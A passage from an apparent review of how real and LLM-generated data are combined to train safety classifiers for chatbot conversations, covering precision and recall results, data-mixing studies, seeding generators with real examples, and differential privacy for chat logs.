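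The real chats contained examples of only 66 of the 91 listed risks. They included 23 snippets with bias or stereotyping and none with identity abuse. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each risk, and DeepSeek R1, which refused less often, turned them into 1,572 conversations. After filtering, these conversations supplied 8,450 snippets covering 78 of the 91 risks.

Some of the missing risks, such as an inadequate privacy policy, can't occur within a conversation. Six others are missing because the models refused to write examples of them. These include some of the most serious harms, such as chatbots initiating abusive sexual interactions, helping to simulate child abuse or producing hate speech. For ethical reasons, the researchers decided not to write those examples by hand.

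They trained a classifier on both sources, then trained it again with one source left out. *Precision* is the share of flagged snippets that are risky, and *recall* is the share of risky snippets that the classifier flags.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Generated only | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Real only | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

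Yu and colleagues conclude that generated examples are particularly important for detecting rare and varied risks. That may be true, but 2,124 of the 2,921 test snippets came from the same generating process, and they report no separate score for the 797 real ones. Recall could have fallen without generated training data simply because the classifier had not been trained on text in the generators' style. For identity abuse, every test example is generated, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier detects real cases.

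The number of training examples also differs between the rows, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The paper lists 8,450 generated and 1,078 real training snippets, but 8,450 is the size of the whole generated set, so the training data would include every generated test snippet. The researchers probably used 6,326 generated and 3,202 real snippets, which fit the totals.

The effect of the real chats is clearer, because most of the safe snippets in the test are probably real. When the real chats were left out of training, precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80. With 1,852 risky and 1,069 safe snippets in the test, this means the share of safe snippets wrongly flagged rose from about 21% to 38%. A likely reason is that every generated conversation was supposed to contain a risk, so even its safe snippets come from troubling conversations; only the real chats show teenagers having ordinary conversations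 with a chatbot.

#### A test on real game chat

Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, added generated examples to real messages and tested only on real ones. The data are 42,959 chat messages from the online game *World of Tanks*, which players wrote in several languages. They include just 60 threats and 24 extremist messages. Asking a model to invent more produced generic sentences without the players' slang, so Pulipaka had it paraphrase real messages from the four rarest categories instead. He varied the share of paraphrases in the training data of a Llama model:

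| Paraphrases in the training data | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on real test messages | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.465 | 0.585 | 0.534 |

Noise is a more likely explanation for the jagged results than Pulipaka's conclusion that 5% is the best share and that small departures from it do serious harm. The paper reports no repeated runs, and its F1 score gives equal weight to all six categories, although the test contains only eight threats and three extremist messages. The best classifier caught all three extremist messages, but missing one would have lowered its overall score by about 0.032, more than the 0.026 gained by adding paraphrases. Choosing by validation score would also have meant using no paraphrases.

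### How much a small real sample adds

Experiments on other tasks show more clearly how the share of real data affects performance. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human-written training examples with generated ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% of them lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained entirely on generated data. Matching the gain from a little human data took at least ten times as many generated examples.

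*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that, with the dataset size fixed, replacing even 10% of the real examples with generated ones made the model's predictions on test data worse, and the harm grew with the share replaced. This finding and the earlier result can both be true, because each generated example in such an experiment takes the place of a real one. If generated examples are somewhat less useful than real ones, we would expect a small loss with each replacement.

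Builders usually have some real examples already and must decide whether to add generated ones. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) reports that models for grading students' written answers did best on human-labelled test data when trained on 80% generated and 20% human-labelled examples. The best ratio probably depends on how many human-labelled examples are available. A survey, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), finds that generated data help less as the amount of real data grows. It also reports that variety in the generated text matters less in a mixture, because the real examples already supply some.

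#### Comparing equal budgets

Mixing human and generated data doesn't always help. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and generated *preference data*, the pairs of answers, with a label for the better one, that companies use to train chatbots. The researchers estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a generated one between one and two cents, then gave both sources the same budget.

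At every budget up to $1,000, generated data did at least as well as human data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best result from generated data on general helpfulness, but none did on summarising. The researchers also tried spending 95% to 99% of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on generated data. On average, no mixture beat the better single source. Judges preferred Llama's summaries to the reference summaries 52% to 56% of the time after training on a mixture, 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on generated data alone.

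The judge was a language model, which may favour text by other models, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The human data also came from older projects of uneven quality. More importantly for a safety dataset, training only on a small human sample sometimes made a model worse. One model's success rate at summarising fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and recovered only after about 6,000. By contrast, the 125 examples in the experiments by Ashok and May helped models that had already trained on plenty of generated data.

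The price difference is also much smaller when people label everything. In the previous section's budget for 4,000 contexts, a finished example costs about $2.52 if a person writes the context and $1.28 if a model does. If one human-written example is worth ten generated ones, as Ashok and May's results suggest for the first few human-written examples, it gives about five times as much value per dollar. If a model also did the checking and labelling, a generated example would cost only a few cents and would be better value. Nobody seems to have measured how many generated examples one human-written example is worth for conversations with safety labels.

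Builders can measure the value of generated data by training two series of classifiers on their own data. One series trains on the full generated set plus 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 real conversations, and the other trains on the same real conversations alone. The difference in scores at each size shows how much the generated set adds. If the scores meet at 400, a builder who already has 400 real conversations gains nothing from adding generated ones.

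### Using real conversations to guide generation

Real examples can also go into the generator's prompt as *seeds*. Pulipaka's paraphrases are a simple version of this, and HaloGuard's style anchoring uses real requests as models of tone and length. The choice of seeds can matter as much as their number. *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for real examples that lead a model to write the most useful training data. It generates text from different examples, checks whether the text improves the classifier and concentrates on the examples that work best.

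A paraphrase of a test message leaks test content into the training data, so the builder has to split the real data into training and test sets before generating anything. Pulipaka did this and kept the validation data entirely real. Paraphrases also inherit the labels of their seed messages, including the wrong ones. In the game chat, 13.4% of the training messages had the same text as another message but a different label, so at least some of the seeds were probably mislabelled.

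Seeding can also expose private information, because a model that rewrites a user's conversation may keep identifying details even when instructed not to. A company that wants to share data based on its own logs needs a stronger safeguard than a prompt instruction.

### Private copies of real logs

*Differential privacy* provides such a safeguard, in the form of a mathematical limit on how much the published text can depend on any one person. Suppose D is a set of chat logs and D′ is the same set without one user. A method M for generating text is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs S,

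P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's chats are in the logs. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, reading the generated data can raise that estimate to at most 73%. If ε is 8, the estimate could rise to 99.97%, so the formal guarantee offers little protection. Without ε, readers can't judge how strong the guarantee is for a dataset described as "differentially private".

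*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a practical guide to producing data of this kind. There are two common approaches for text:

- **Private training.** A language model trains on the real conversations. At each step the training program limits the influence of any one example and adds random noise. The model then writes new conversations.
- **Private selection.** A model that has never seen the logs writes many candidate conversations. A program counts how many real conversations are closest to each candidate and adds random noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts, and the process repeats.

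The second approach doesn't require training the model, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can't modify. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) explores a related way of combining private examples with public models.

A limit on each conversation gives weaker protection to people with several conversations in the log. If ε is 1 per conversation, it is 5 for someone with five conversations, which would allow the 50% estimate to rise to 99.3%. Setting the limit per person requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person, which nobody can work out reliably for WildChat.

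The noise added for differential privacy lowers the quality of the text (*Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, 2025). For a safety dataset, losing rare cases may be worse than clumsier language, because builders need those cases most. A method that hides any one person's influence can reproduce behaviour that thousands of users share, such as asking for sexual stories. It will have difficulty reproducing a kind of grooming or threat that occurs in only two or three people's chats, because so few examples are hard to tell apart from the noise.

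The guarantee also covers only the logs. It doesn't prevent the model from repeating personal details it memorised during its original training, and it doesn't make the labels correct. A company that holds real logs could train one classifier on the originals and another on private copies, test both on later conversations and publish the difference.
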